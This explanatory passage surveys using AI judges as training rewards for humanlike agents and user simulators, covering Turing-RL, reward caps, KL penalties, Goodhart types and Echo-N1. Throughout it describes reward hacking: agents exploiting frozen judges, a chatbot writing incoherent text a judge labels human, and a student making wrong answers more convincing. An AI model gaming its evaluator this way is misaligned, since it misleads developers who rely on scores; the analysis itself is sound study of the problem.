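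Agreement between two prompted judges is weak evidence that either is right. Gehrmann asked models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Two of them, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed 89 per cent of the time, while human raters agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time. He infers that the models rely on similar features. This also limits how much one can learn from evaluating an agent with a different prompted judge from the one used to train it, as Wang and colleagues do.

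*Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) reported better results with a prompted judge that rated how natural conversations with coding agents were. On 360 dialogues, the judge's agreement with people, corrected for chance, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect. It also ranked every pair of systems correctly, but that test included only pairs between which people saw a significant difference.

How well a judge agrees with people also depends on the quality being rated. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that prompted judges' ratings of single samples correlated with people's at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each model, much as it had with ADEM.

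### How far to trust the human raters

All these measures of agreement treat people's ratings as the standard, but the ratings contain errors too. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) showed 20 people conversations between an assistant and a user, who was either a person or a simulator. The raters called the real users human 80.0 per cent of the time, the new simulator 80.4 per cent and an older one 46.5 per cent. A judge that recognised every real user would therefore disagree with the raters about one in five real users. A discriminator's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the raters' verdicts, but that figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from the discriminator's errors.

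Noise in human ratings limits how closely a judge can agree with them. ADEM's data had one rating per reply, with a reported agreement of 0.63 between raters. If that is roughly the reliability of a single rating, even a judge that predicted average opinion perfectly could not exceed a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.63} \approx 0.79$ with single ratings. ADEM's correlation was well below that, at 0.44, so noisy ratings can explain only part of its shortfall.

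In some settings people hardly do better than chance at telling humans from machines. *HAL* (2026) reports that human judges were right 54.6 per cent of the time on a filtered set of Turing test transcripts. A model that learned to reproduce their verdicts exactly would be no more accurate. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises older studies with similar results. In one, readers identified the authorship of poems correctly 46.6 per cent of the time and gave the machine's poems higher ratings for rhythm and beauty.

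Experience and fatigue also affect people's ratings. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news articles from 1,054 people for *Can Humans Tell?* and found that participants could not reliably tell machine writing from human writing. Those who claimed more expertise in the subject were more accurate. Accuracy fell after about 30 articles, but participants averaged only about two judgments each, so few could have judged that many.

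A judge who is fooled may just be bad at judging. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) acknowledges this about its 36 Turing test games in Finnish, which ended with 17 correct final verdicts, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators chose a simulated coding user over the real one in 46 per cent of 312 judgments (95 per cent confidence interval 40.5 to 51.6). The paper draws the less cautious conclusion that human evaluators generally cannot tell the two apart. But the interval is also compatible with annotators picking out the real user almost 60 per cent of the time, and four other annotators might have done better still.

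### Choosing what to compare a judge with

If the agent has to match human behaviour, as a user simulator does, the judge should predict whether behaviour actually came from a human or an agent. People's opinions are a poor substitute because people don't notice uniformity and often mistake other humans for agents. The judge should be tested on humans whose behaviour it has never seen, which would have exposed the discriminator that memorised block positions.

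Which user simulator ranks higher can depend on the measure. *MIMESIS* (2026) scored simulated users from 1 to 5 for similarity to real writing style, and also measured how far a judge's accuracy at telling them from real users was from 50 per cent, the level expected by chance. Claude Opus 5 beat the study's own small model on style, by 3.92 to 3.70. But the judge found the small model's conversations harder to distinguish from real ones than Claude's, on which its accuracy was 42 percentage points from chance. This evidence favours the small model for anyone who needs realistic users.

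For a game character or a companion chatbot, average opinion is the better standard, provided the raters resemble the intended audience. A stable average requires several raters per item. The target should be the rate at which those raters call real people human, which may be 80 per cent rather than 100.

Expert opinion suits an agent that will meet people who know its habits, and it can reveal signs that a learned judge has missed. But expertise doesn't always transfer from one model to another. One of the experienced readers caught at least 87 per cent of GPT-4o's articles but 80 per cent of Claude's, and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the human articles in the Claude batch. That reader relied heavily on spotting overused words and didn't know which ones Claude overused.

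To use the judge as a reward, its makers also need people's opinions on which of two imperfect attempts is more humanlike, because labels for whether a human or an agent made each attempt can't rank two attempts by the same agent.

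## Turning the judge's verdict into a reward

A judge scores each piece of behaviour. Developers can use that score to choose between trained agents, to choose among one agent's attempts, or to reward the agent during training. These uses differ in how much information reaches the agent and how much harm the judge's errors can do.

### Selecting without training

The least demanding use of a judge is to score a few finished agents and keep the one with the highest average. The judge only has to rank averages, and the scores from ADEM, the judge of Twitter replies, agreed with people's far better on averages than on single replies. Developers can also use a judge to choose between copies of one agent saved at different points in its training. This is often worthwhile because the last copy isn't always the best, as *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* found when it tested saved copies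 for accuracy. But selection can only find behaviour that one of the candidates already shows. An average also doesn't show how an agent earned it, so the agent that stops at every junction could be chosen for its excellent average.

In best-of-n selection, one agent makes $n$ attempts and the developers keep the highest-scoring one. The agent doesn't change, and every output requires $n$ attempts and $n$ judgments. In the junction example, the frozen judge scores stopping highest and bumping into the wall lowest. With three attempts, the agent stops if any of the three attempts stops, which has probability $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.49$.

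| Attempts per output | Stops | Runs on | Bumps | $TV$ from humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 49% | 45% | 6% | 0.05 |
| 16 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 0.47 |

Three attempts bring the agent very close to the human mix of 50, 40 and 10 per cent, but sixteen leave it further from that mix than it was at the start.

### Scores as rewards

Reinforcement learning changes the agent itself. The experiments below all use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The agent makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the algorithm standardises their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ to get an advantage for each attempt:

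$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

It then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Only relative differences within the group matter, so doubling every reward would not change the update.

There are several ways to turn a judge's probability $D$ into the reward. For the three behaviours at the junction, using natural logarithms, they give:

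| Behaviour | Probability $D$ | Yes or no ($D > 0.5$) | Log probability $\log D$ | Log-ratio $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0.71 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.92 |
| Runs on | 0.50 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Bumps | 0.20 | 0 | −1.61 | −1.39 |

The yes-or-no reward discards the most information. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses one, with a discriminator and a threshold of 0.5. An agent gains nothing by raising its score from 0.51 to 0.99, so it has less incentive to exaggerate whatever the judge scores highly. But it also gains nothing by improving from 0.01 to 0.49. If four attempts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, they all get a reward of 0, and the agent can't learn which was better. With the probability as the reward, their advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

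*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* reports that when a small model was rewarded with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, all four attempts got the same reward in 74 to 93 per cent of groups. When the reward was the logarithm of a judge's probability, this happened in at most 1.1 per cent of groups.

Taking the logarithm stretches the low end of the scale, so an improvement from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much reward as one from 0.4 to 0.8. This helps early in training, when no attempt looks human. The log-ratio also stretches the high end and has no ceiling, so the agent can always increase its reward by looking more human to the judge. Its advantage is that, for the ideal judge, it equals $\log(p_{\text{human}}/p_{\text{agent}})$, and its average over the agent's own behaviour is highest, at zero, when the agent matches humans exactly. This holds only if the judge is updated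 as the agent changes. If the judge is frozen, always stopping remains the best strategy under all four rewards.

The same study compared the four forms in short training runs on mathematics and programming questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 13.3 percentage points with the log probability, 9.3 with the log-ratio, 9.0 with the plain probability and 7.3 with the yes-or-no verdict. The study ran each form only once per subject, with standard errors of about 2 points, so the order of the last three means little. The runs measured accuracy, and a different form could be best for human-likeness.

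Standardising the scores hides how far apart they are. Attempts that score 0.100, 0.101, 0.102 and 0.103 get the same advantages as attempts that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. When attempts are about equally good, the judge's random errors therefore affect the agent's training as strongly as real differences would. The Navigation Turing Test classifiers already rank imperfect agents poorly, so standardising adds a reason to follow Devlin and colleagues' advice not to use these classifiers as rewards.

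### Comparing an attempt with a real human response

A judge can also compare the attempt with what a real person did in the same situation, so it doesn't have to predict what a human response would look like. The result depends partly on luck in which human reply is used, since a bland attempt may beat a careless reply but lose to a characteristic one. Much of that luck cancels out if the algorithm compares every attempt in a group with the same human reply.

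The order of the two responses can be a bigger problem. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* reports a test in which DeepSeek V4 Flash had to pick its own response over one by a smaller model. Its probability of picking the smaller model's response was 54 to 69 percentage points higher when that response came first than when it came second. Randomising the order removes such a bias on average, but not within a group. If some of the four attempts come first and others second, the order may determine most of the differences in reward. The paper proposes using one order for the whole group but doesn't test this by training an agent.

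### How Turing-RL works

Wang and colleagues built their method, Turing-RL, on this kind of comparison. Their simulator has to write a particular person's next message to a chatbot or next comment in a Reddit thread. For each person, they set aside two to four earlier conversations, or two to six Reddit threads, as a history. Another language model summarises the history as a short description of the person's habits. The simulator, a version of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, receives the history, the description and the current conversation, then writes some reasoning and a reply.

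Training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the simulator learns to reproduce real replies, along with reasoning that a model wrote to explain each one. The second stage uses conversations from a different set of people. The simulator writes four candidate replies at a time, and GRPO updates it based on their rewards.

The judge is Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has about fifty times as many parameters as the simulator. It receives the person's history, the current conversation, and the real and simulated replies in random order. Its prompt is a long marking scheme that gives each reply up to one point for responding to the right thing, one for having a goal this person might have, and one for matching the person's style and length. The scheme deducts points for copying, for speaking from the wrong person's position, for attacking claims nobody made, and for sounding like an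 assistant. The difference between the two totals determines a rating $s$ from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 means the totals are within a quarter of a point of each other, and higher ratings mean the simulated reply looks more like the real person's.

In one example from training, a user asked where rain comes from, and the chatbot answered and offered to explain the water cycle. The real user then wrote "is it safe to drink the rain", while the simulator wrote "What is the water cycle?" The judge gave the simulated reply full marks for responding to the conversation but only 0.3 for style, because this user typed in lower case and often left out question marks. The totals were 2.8 for the real reply and 2.0 for the simulated one, so the rating was 3.

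The reward is

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

| Rating $s$ | Meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The real reply is definitely the human one | 0 |
| 4 | The judge cannot tell | 0.50 |
| 5 | The simulated reply looks somewhat more human | 0.67 |
| 7 | The simulated reply definitely looks like the human one | 0.67 |

The paper describes this as normalising the score to a 0 to 1 scale, but the reward never exceeds 4/6. The smaller range wouldn't affect GRPO training if this were the only reward, but it matters a little here because there is also a length penalty, which isn't scaled down to match.

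The penalty applies when a reply's length is outside 60 to 140 per cent of the real reply's length for chat, or 80 to 110 per cent for Reddit. A Reddit reply half as long as the real one loses 0.17, about as much as one point on the judge's scale, and one twice as long loses 0.12. Wang and colleagues argue against training a simulator to match a single real reply, because the same person could have said many different things. Those replies could also have varied in length, so the penalty brings back some of that matching.

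### Why the reward has a cap

Wang and colleagues capped the rating at 5 to prevent reward hacking, another name for exploitation. They argue that a reply that looks substantially more human than an actual person's reply is undesirable and a possible sign of hacking. They report in a footnote that they saw this happen in preliminary experiments.

The cap removes the incentive to move from a rating of 5 to a 7, but the simulator still gets more reward for a 5 than for a 4. A perfect simulator's replies would come from the same distribution as the person's, so with the order randomised, ratings above 4 would be exactly as common as ratings below. If the ratings were 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 equally often, the cap would turn the 6 into a 5, and the average reward would be 0.47. A simulator that got a 5 every time would average 0.67, even though a judge that detected the pattern could identify its replies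 by how consistently they beat the real ones.

Capping the reward at 4 would only partly solve this. The perfect simulator would still lose reward whenever its reply was less typical than the real one, and a simulator that never fell below 4 would earn more. Real people are sometimes unconvincing, but any reward that rises with the rating of each reply discourages the agent from being unconvincing too. To reward being indistinguishable from real people, the developers would have to assess many replies together and aim for an average rating of 4 or, better still, the same spread of ratings that real people get.

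### The rival rewards

Wang and colleagues trained two other simulators from the same starting point. The first, Sim-RL, was rewarded for similarity to the person's real reply. A judge picked out one to three key points in the real reply, scored how well the simulated reply covered them, and subtracted points for unsupported extra content. This reward teaches the simulator what the person said on one occasion, so a reply the person could easily have written scores badly if it makes a different point.

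The other, Logprob-RL, needed no judge. Its reward was the average log probability that the simulator, after its own reasoning, gave to each word or word fragment of the real reply. Unlike any of the judges' verdicts, this reward penalizes a simulator that always writes typical replies, because it gives a very low probability to the unusual things that people sometimes write and loses reward each time one appears. In the junction example, an agent that always stops gives running on a probability of zero, so it receives an infinite penalty the first time a human runs on.

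The idea for this reward came from *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, which reached almost the opposite conclusion about judges. Its experiments trained models to continue everyday conversations. Two annotators preferred the reply from the model trained on log-probability to the real one in 49.75 per cent of comparisons, up from 36.5 per cent before training. Models rewarded by a judge for similarity and completeness never won a comparison. They had learned to write long, over-accommodating replies.

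The two studies are hard to compare directly. The judge in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* had only 3 billion parameters, and a model can easily make its replies more complete by writing more. The similarity judge that Wang and colleagues used deducted points for extra content, which may be why Sim-RL did not fail in the same way. Their version of the log-probability method may have been weaker than the original, because they left out a component that trains directly on the real replies after finding that training was more stable without it. This version scored below both Sim-RL and Turing-RL with their evaluation judge, and they did not test it on people.

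### What 360 people thought

Each of the 360 participants read ten users' histories and chose which of two replies each user had really written. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 75 per cent on questions about what they had just read. The table gives the share of judgments in which participants picked the simulated reply, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Simulator | Chat | Reddit |
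|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | .49 ± .061 | .41 ± .045 |
| Sim-RL (similarity reward) | .50 ± .055 | .52 ± .049 |
| Turing-RL | .57 ± .050 | .50 ± .051 |

The clearest improvement is on Reddit, where reinforcement learning raised the rate from .41 to .50 (p = 0.0095). But the similarity reward did just as well there, so this result doesn't favour the Turing reward. On chat, Turing-RL beat the starting model (p = 0.044) and Sim-RL (p = 0.022). However, Wang and colleagues made four comparisons, and after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, only the Reddit improvement over the starting model stays below 0.05.

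A perfect simulator would have a win rate of .50, but the paper treats .57 as the best result on chat. People picked the simulator's replies more often than the real users' replies, and the confidence interval excludes .50. Reversing their choices would have identified the real user 57 per cent of the time. The evaluation judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaned the same way, giving one version of Turing-RL an average of 4.26 on chat, where 4 is neutral. Like the winning bots at the 2012 BotPrize, the simulator seems to have become slightly more human-looking than the humans, which its reward encourages.

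A win rate of .50 may just mean that participants were inattentive. On chat, the starting model already had a win rate of .49, which left little room for participants' judgments to show any improvement.

### Comparing the participants with Claude

Wang and colleagues tested whether their participants were worse judges than Claude Sonnet 4.6. For 50 users in each setting, they compared how often the majority of participants and the majority of Claude's ratings identified the real reply. Claude was generally more accurate, except for Turing-RL on chat, where the two did about equally well. Turing-RL was the hardest simulator for both to tell from real users.

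The comparison favours Claude somewhat. The researchers left out its ratings of 4, which let it skip uncertain cases, while participants had to choose every time. Claude also had a detailed marking scheme. Participants had only the histories and the two replies, and averaged 51 seconds per judgment for chat and 73 for Reddit.

Even a more accurate judge can share weaknesses with the one that supplied the reward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator may learn to exploit systematic blind spots in its training judge. They say their human study only partly addresses this, and call for closer analysis of where judges and people disagree. Using Claude for the evaluation guards against errors peculiar to Qwen, but both models received the same marking scheme, which lists signs of an assistant such as overused dashes, semicolons and stock phrases like "let's break this down". A simulator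 that learned to avoid everything on the list would do well with both judges, even if it still showed other signs.

The simulator's advantage did carry over to a type of conversation it had not trained on. On dialogues in which users ask an assistant to complete tasks such as booking a ride, Claude gave Turing-RL an average of 3.86, compared with 3.65 for Sim-RL and 3.27 for the starting model. All three averages are below 4, so there was no sign of overshooting here.

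### A language model as the target

User simulators have no answer key, so the only way to check a simulated reply is to ask another judge. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* applies the same kind of reward to a problem that has an answer key, training a weak language model (the student) to pass for a stronger one (the teacher). The researchers could then test whether fooling the judge had made the student better at anything else.

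The student is Qwen2.5-1.5B, and DeepSeek V4 Flash is both the teacher and the judge. The student answers a question, and the teacher is given the question and answer and told to output 1 if it wrote the answer or 0 if it didn't. For database queries, the prompt instead asks whether the teacher would plausibly have written the answer. The reward is the log probability that the teacher assigns to 1. The teacher never supplies an answer, and the student gets no feedback on whether its answer is correct. The researchers trained the student separately on four subjects, three times per subject, and tested it on new questions.

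| Test | Student before | After training to fool the teacher | After training on correctness | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 57.9% | 70.3% | 69.0% | 83.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.7% | 68.8% | 71.9% | 96.3% |
| KodCode (programming) | 38.8% | 44.3% | 47.0% | 67.1% |
| Spider (database queries) | 47.9% | 59.8% | 59.0% | 78.2% |

In all twelve runs, the student became more accurate and better at fooling the teacher. On two of the tests it did slightly better than a student rewarded for correct answers, though those differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

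The reward worked because the teacher is right much more often than the student, so a correct answer is evidence that the teacher wrote it. To check this, the researchers made correct answers wrong by changing a detail, such as a final number or a single operator in a program. This lowered the reward more than adding a heading did. In every subject, the correct version earned the higher reward in at least 91.5 per cent of comparisons. But the edits to the mathematics answers changed the result and left the working intact, so the teacher may have been reacting to the contradiction between the two.

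The student also learned to make wrong answers more convincing. The teacher estimated the probability that it had written each answer itself. For the student's wrong answers, the average estimate rose from 0.36–0.40 on the first pass through the database questions to 0.47–0.49 on the second. For correct answers, it stayed at about 0.95.

A further experiment used GPT-5 Mini as the teacher. Because its probabilities aren't available, the researchers put the question to it ten times for each answer and set the reward to $\log\frac{m+1}{12}$, where $m$ is the number of responses that identified the answer as GPT-5 Mini's own. Accuracy rose by 7 to 16 percentage points in three subjects, with one run in each. In mathematics it fell from 55.7 to 33.1 per cent, even though the share of responses identifying the student's answers as GPT-5 Mini's own rose from 85 to 88 per cent during training. The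 student had begun to write its final answers in mathematical typesetting code, which nothing in the reward discouraged but the program that marked the test did not accept. Some of those answers may well have been correct.

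## How an agent games a judge that stays fixed

Suppose an agent and humans choose among the same three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$, but in different proportions. The agent's developers build the ideal judge for its current behavior, freeze the judge, and use its score as the reward.

| Behaviour | Humans | Agent before training | Frozen judge's score | Agent after training | Fresh judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
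| $a$ | 50% | 20% | 0.714 | 100% | 0.333 |
| $b$ | 40% | 20% | 0.667 | 0% | 1 |
| $c$ | 10% | 60% | 0.143 | 0% | 1 |

The agent learns to do $a$ every time because $a$ has the highest frozen score. Its mean score rises from 0.36 to 0.71, above the humans' 0.64. But the best fresh judge still identifies it 75 per cent of the time, so the whole rise in score is exploitation. The agent used to stand out because it did $c$ too often, and now it stands out because it never does $b$ or $c$. In the junction example, by contrast, this kind of training made the agent easier to spot.

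Although $a$ and $b$ score almost the same, training that goes on long enough moves all of the agent's behaviour from $b$ to $a$. The mean score is a weighted average, so each one per cent of behaviour moved adds about 0.0005 to it, with no offsetting penalty.

### Selecting the judge's errors

In this example, the frozen scores were exactly right when training began. Real judges also make mistakes, and choosing the highest-scoring behaviour tends to favour behaviour that the judge overrates.

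Suppose a judge's score is the sum of true quality (how human the behaviour is) and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so if the agent makes 100 attempts, its highest score averages $2.51 \times \sqrt2 \approx 3.55$.

The true quality of that attempt is much lower. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. With both means at zero, it is

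$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}.$$

Quality and error have equal variances here, so on average half of the winning score is error, and the winning attempt has an expected quality of about 1.77. With a perfect judge, its expected quality would be 2.51. With a worse judge, whose error has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the expected winning score rises to 5.61 while the expected quality of the winning attempt falls to 1.12.

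With normally distributed errors, selection is still worth doing, because expected quality always rises with the score. That can stop being true if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning usually modest but occasionally enormous. With errors from a Cauchy distribution, an extreme case, the highest score among 100 attempts is typically about 46. Nearly all of that must be error, since a normally distributed quality almost never reaches 5. The expected quality of the chosen attempt is about 0.06, hardly better than picking one at random. With 1,000 attempts, the expected quality falls to about 0.006.

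A judge's probability stays between 0 and 1, so it can't be off by that much, while the log-ratio reward is unbounded. But the probability can still be close to 1 for text no person would write.

A fixed judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar outputs, so treating its errors as independent also makes it look safer than it is. Independent errors would average out over many attempts, and the agent could learn nothing from them. Best-of-$n$ selection finds a repeatable mistake by luck, but reinforcement learning can train the agent to trigger it in every reply.

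### Different ways for a score to fail

Gao and colleagues interpret their results using a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), which divides Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types.

Regressional Goodhart is the selection of errors just described. If the errors are normally distributed, this effect alone makes the score too optimistic but does not make further optimisation harmful.

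Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes behaviour outside the range of the judge's training examples. Gao and colleagues give the example of a judge trained only on cases where longer answers were better, which keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The three-behaviour agent fails in a similar way. Its frozen scores were correct for an agent that did $a$ a fifth of the time, but are badly wrong for one that always does $a$.

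In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Devlin and colleagues trimmed one such feature, a pause, from their human recordings. An agent could have copied the pause without moving any more like a person.

In adversarial Goodhart, the agent actively manipulates the judge. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in their experiments because their models were too weak, but they warned that stronger models might do this and that their results might then no longer hold.

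### The rise and fall of true quality

Those experiments measured how far a model can be optimised against a fixed judge before the judge's scores become unreliable. Asking people at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, a judge trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small judge and checked the results with the gold model. The judges scored the quality of answers rather than their human-likeness.

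To measure how far the agent had moved from where it started, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$KL = \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)},$$

where $\pi(x)$ is how often the agent now produces $x$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is how often it did at the start. It is zero if nothing has changed. For the agent that went from doing $a$ 20 per cent of the time to doing it always, it is $\log 5$, or 1.61. For best-of-$n$ selection, the researchers calculated it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

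With $d = \sqrt{KL}$, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly optimisation eventually reduces it. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best stopping points, $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Best-of-$n$ loses all its gains at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times its own. The agent's score from the small judge kept rising well after the gold score began to fall.

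Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They caution that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$, so agents could gain more from them before quality fell. More training data also helped, but judges of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. A larger agent gained less from training because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller agent's. This is mildly reassuring, although the researchers compared only two sizes.

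Quality also rises and then falls when there is no separate judge to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the exact equation.

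### What a KL penalty limits

Developers often try to stop an agent before the decline by charging it for moving away from its starting point. Instead of the average reward alone, training then maximises

$$E[r(x)] - \lambda\, KL,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the charge. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as the standard objective for training on human feedback. The best strategy under it is to produce each output with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}$. The agent thus keeps its original habits but shifts them towards whatever the judge scores highly, and shifts them further if $\lambda$ is small.

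For the three-behaviour agent, with the frozen score as the reward, this gives:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Mean frozen score | KL | Best fresh judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.36 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 27% | 26% | 46% | 0.44 | 0.04 | 68% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 40% | 9% | 0.64 | 0.59 | 51% |
| 0.05 | 72% | 28% | 0% | 0.70 | 1.02 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0.71 | 1.56 | 75% |
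| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.71 | 1.61 | 75% |

A penalty of 0.2 makes the agent almost indistinguishable from humans. Training first removes the excess of $c$, which is a real improvement, and only later removes $b$. But the frozen score rises throughout the table, so its rise doesn't show the developers when to stop. Stopping once the agent's average score matched the humans' 0.64 would work here, but it isn't safe in general. An agent that did $a$ 87 per cent of the time and $c$ the other 13 would also average 0.64, and a fresh judge could spot it 70 per cent of the time. The cap in Turing-RL's reward has a similar limitation, since it restricts how high a score can go regardless of what behaviour produced it.

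The penalty limits how far the agent moves in any direction. A large penalty preserves the agent's original faults, as in the second row, where the agent still does $c$ nearly half the time. If the penalty is small, it may allow an exploit that needs little movement. Suppose a chatbot already uses a certain stock reply one time in 100, and the judge scores that reply far too highly. Using it every time gives a KL divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6, compared with 5.9 for ordinary best-of-1,000 selection.

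Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. For a given KL divergence, it raised the agent's score from the small judge but did not measurably raise the gold score. They note that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

### Echo-N1 and the strange outputs

The most direct evidence about human-likeness comes from *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to train a companion chatbot to talk like a person. Its first reward came from a prompted judge that labeled each reply as written by a human (1) or a machine (0). The reward kept rising while the chatbot produced increasingly strange text that the judge labeled human.

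One of these outputs, printed in their appendix, opens with "Secular morality?" twice, and the speaker then claims to understand none of that. The speaker goes on to assure the listener at length that they are happy, free, loved, brave and "the hero in my heart", and ends with "you, you, you." Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the output as human with 95 per cent confidence.

Gemini's explanation shows why warning a judge in its prompt may not be enough. The prompt warned about fragmented sentences and exaggerated emotion. Both appear in the explanation, but as signs of a person struggling to put strong feelings into words, on the grounds that a machine would have written something more polished. If the judge treats rough writing as evidence of a human, the agent can raise its score by writing badly.

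Zhang and colleagues collected the outputs that had fooled the judge and used them as a test. They also trained two judges on human and machine replies. One received only the reply, and the other received the preceding conversation as well.

| Judge | Accuracy, ordinary test set | Accuracy, collected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.7% | 28.1% |
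| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Trained judge, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, reply and conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The prompted judges' results on the collected failures partly reflect how the researchers chose the examples. A prompted judge had already misclassified these outputs, so similar judges were likely to do badly on them. The set may also be small, since the percentages are consistent with only about 32 examples. Results on the ordinary test set are better evidence that these models struggled. *Inverse Turing Bench* found that more recent models are better at telling human dialogue from machine dialogue.

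The trained judge that received only the reply was the best on both tests, and its score of 90.6 per cent showed that it recognised the old exploits. But it failed as a reward. The chatbot learned a new exploit, which was to write natural-sounding sentences that did not follow logically from the conversation. The judge could not penalise these because it never received the conversation.

Zhang and colleagues trained the context-aware judge on human dialogues, some with the last reply replaced by a machine's. They also swapped the users' final messages between dialogues while leaving the replies in place, so that the judge had to check whether a reply fitted what came before it. They call this judge "the only viable option" for reinforcement learning, even though it caught less than a third of the collected failures. Oddly, the better reward did much worse on the test of known exploits. The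 failures may have depended little on context, or the chatbot may not have rediscovered them in the later training run.

The later run combined this judge with a second one for empathy, and the reward rose steadily. But it could also rise steadily if the agent were slowly learning to exploit the judge. On the human-likeness part of CharacterEval, a public benchmark, the original model scored 2.85, and the chatbot scored 3.08 after fine-tuning and 3.12 after reinforcement learning, so most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. A panel of four language models rated the naturalness of the finished chatbot's language at 21.7 out of 30, compared with 13.7 for the original model. The panel included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had accepted the speech about secular morality.

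Another judge that tested well but failed in training was WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model used to judge empathy. It was better than the researchers' own 32-billion-parameter judge at picking the more empathetic reply, by 98.0 to 93.3 per cent on familiar data and 78.3 to 69.0 per cent on unfamiliar data. But when used as the reward, it quickly taught the chatbot to write replies of the maximum length. The better replies in WorldPM's training data had usually been longer, so it had learned to reward length itself. Having it compare each reply with a fixed reference answer delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000 but did not prevent it. In the researchers' tests with this model, exploitation also began later with a yes-or-no reward than with a continuous one.

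Detectors of machine-written text have the same vulnerability, because developers can use any detector's score as a reward.

### Judges that reason before scoring

If a judge accepts strange text because it answers too quickly, making it reason first might help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges of answer quality. Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of people. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. They then used the judges to train three small language models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

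The judges that answered immediately failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most agents eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then collapsed. With larger judges, the peak was higher and the collapse came later, as in the earlier experiments. The agent exploited the largest of these judges at all four sizes of KL penalty tested.

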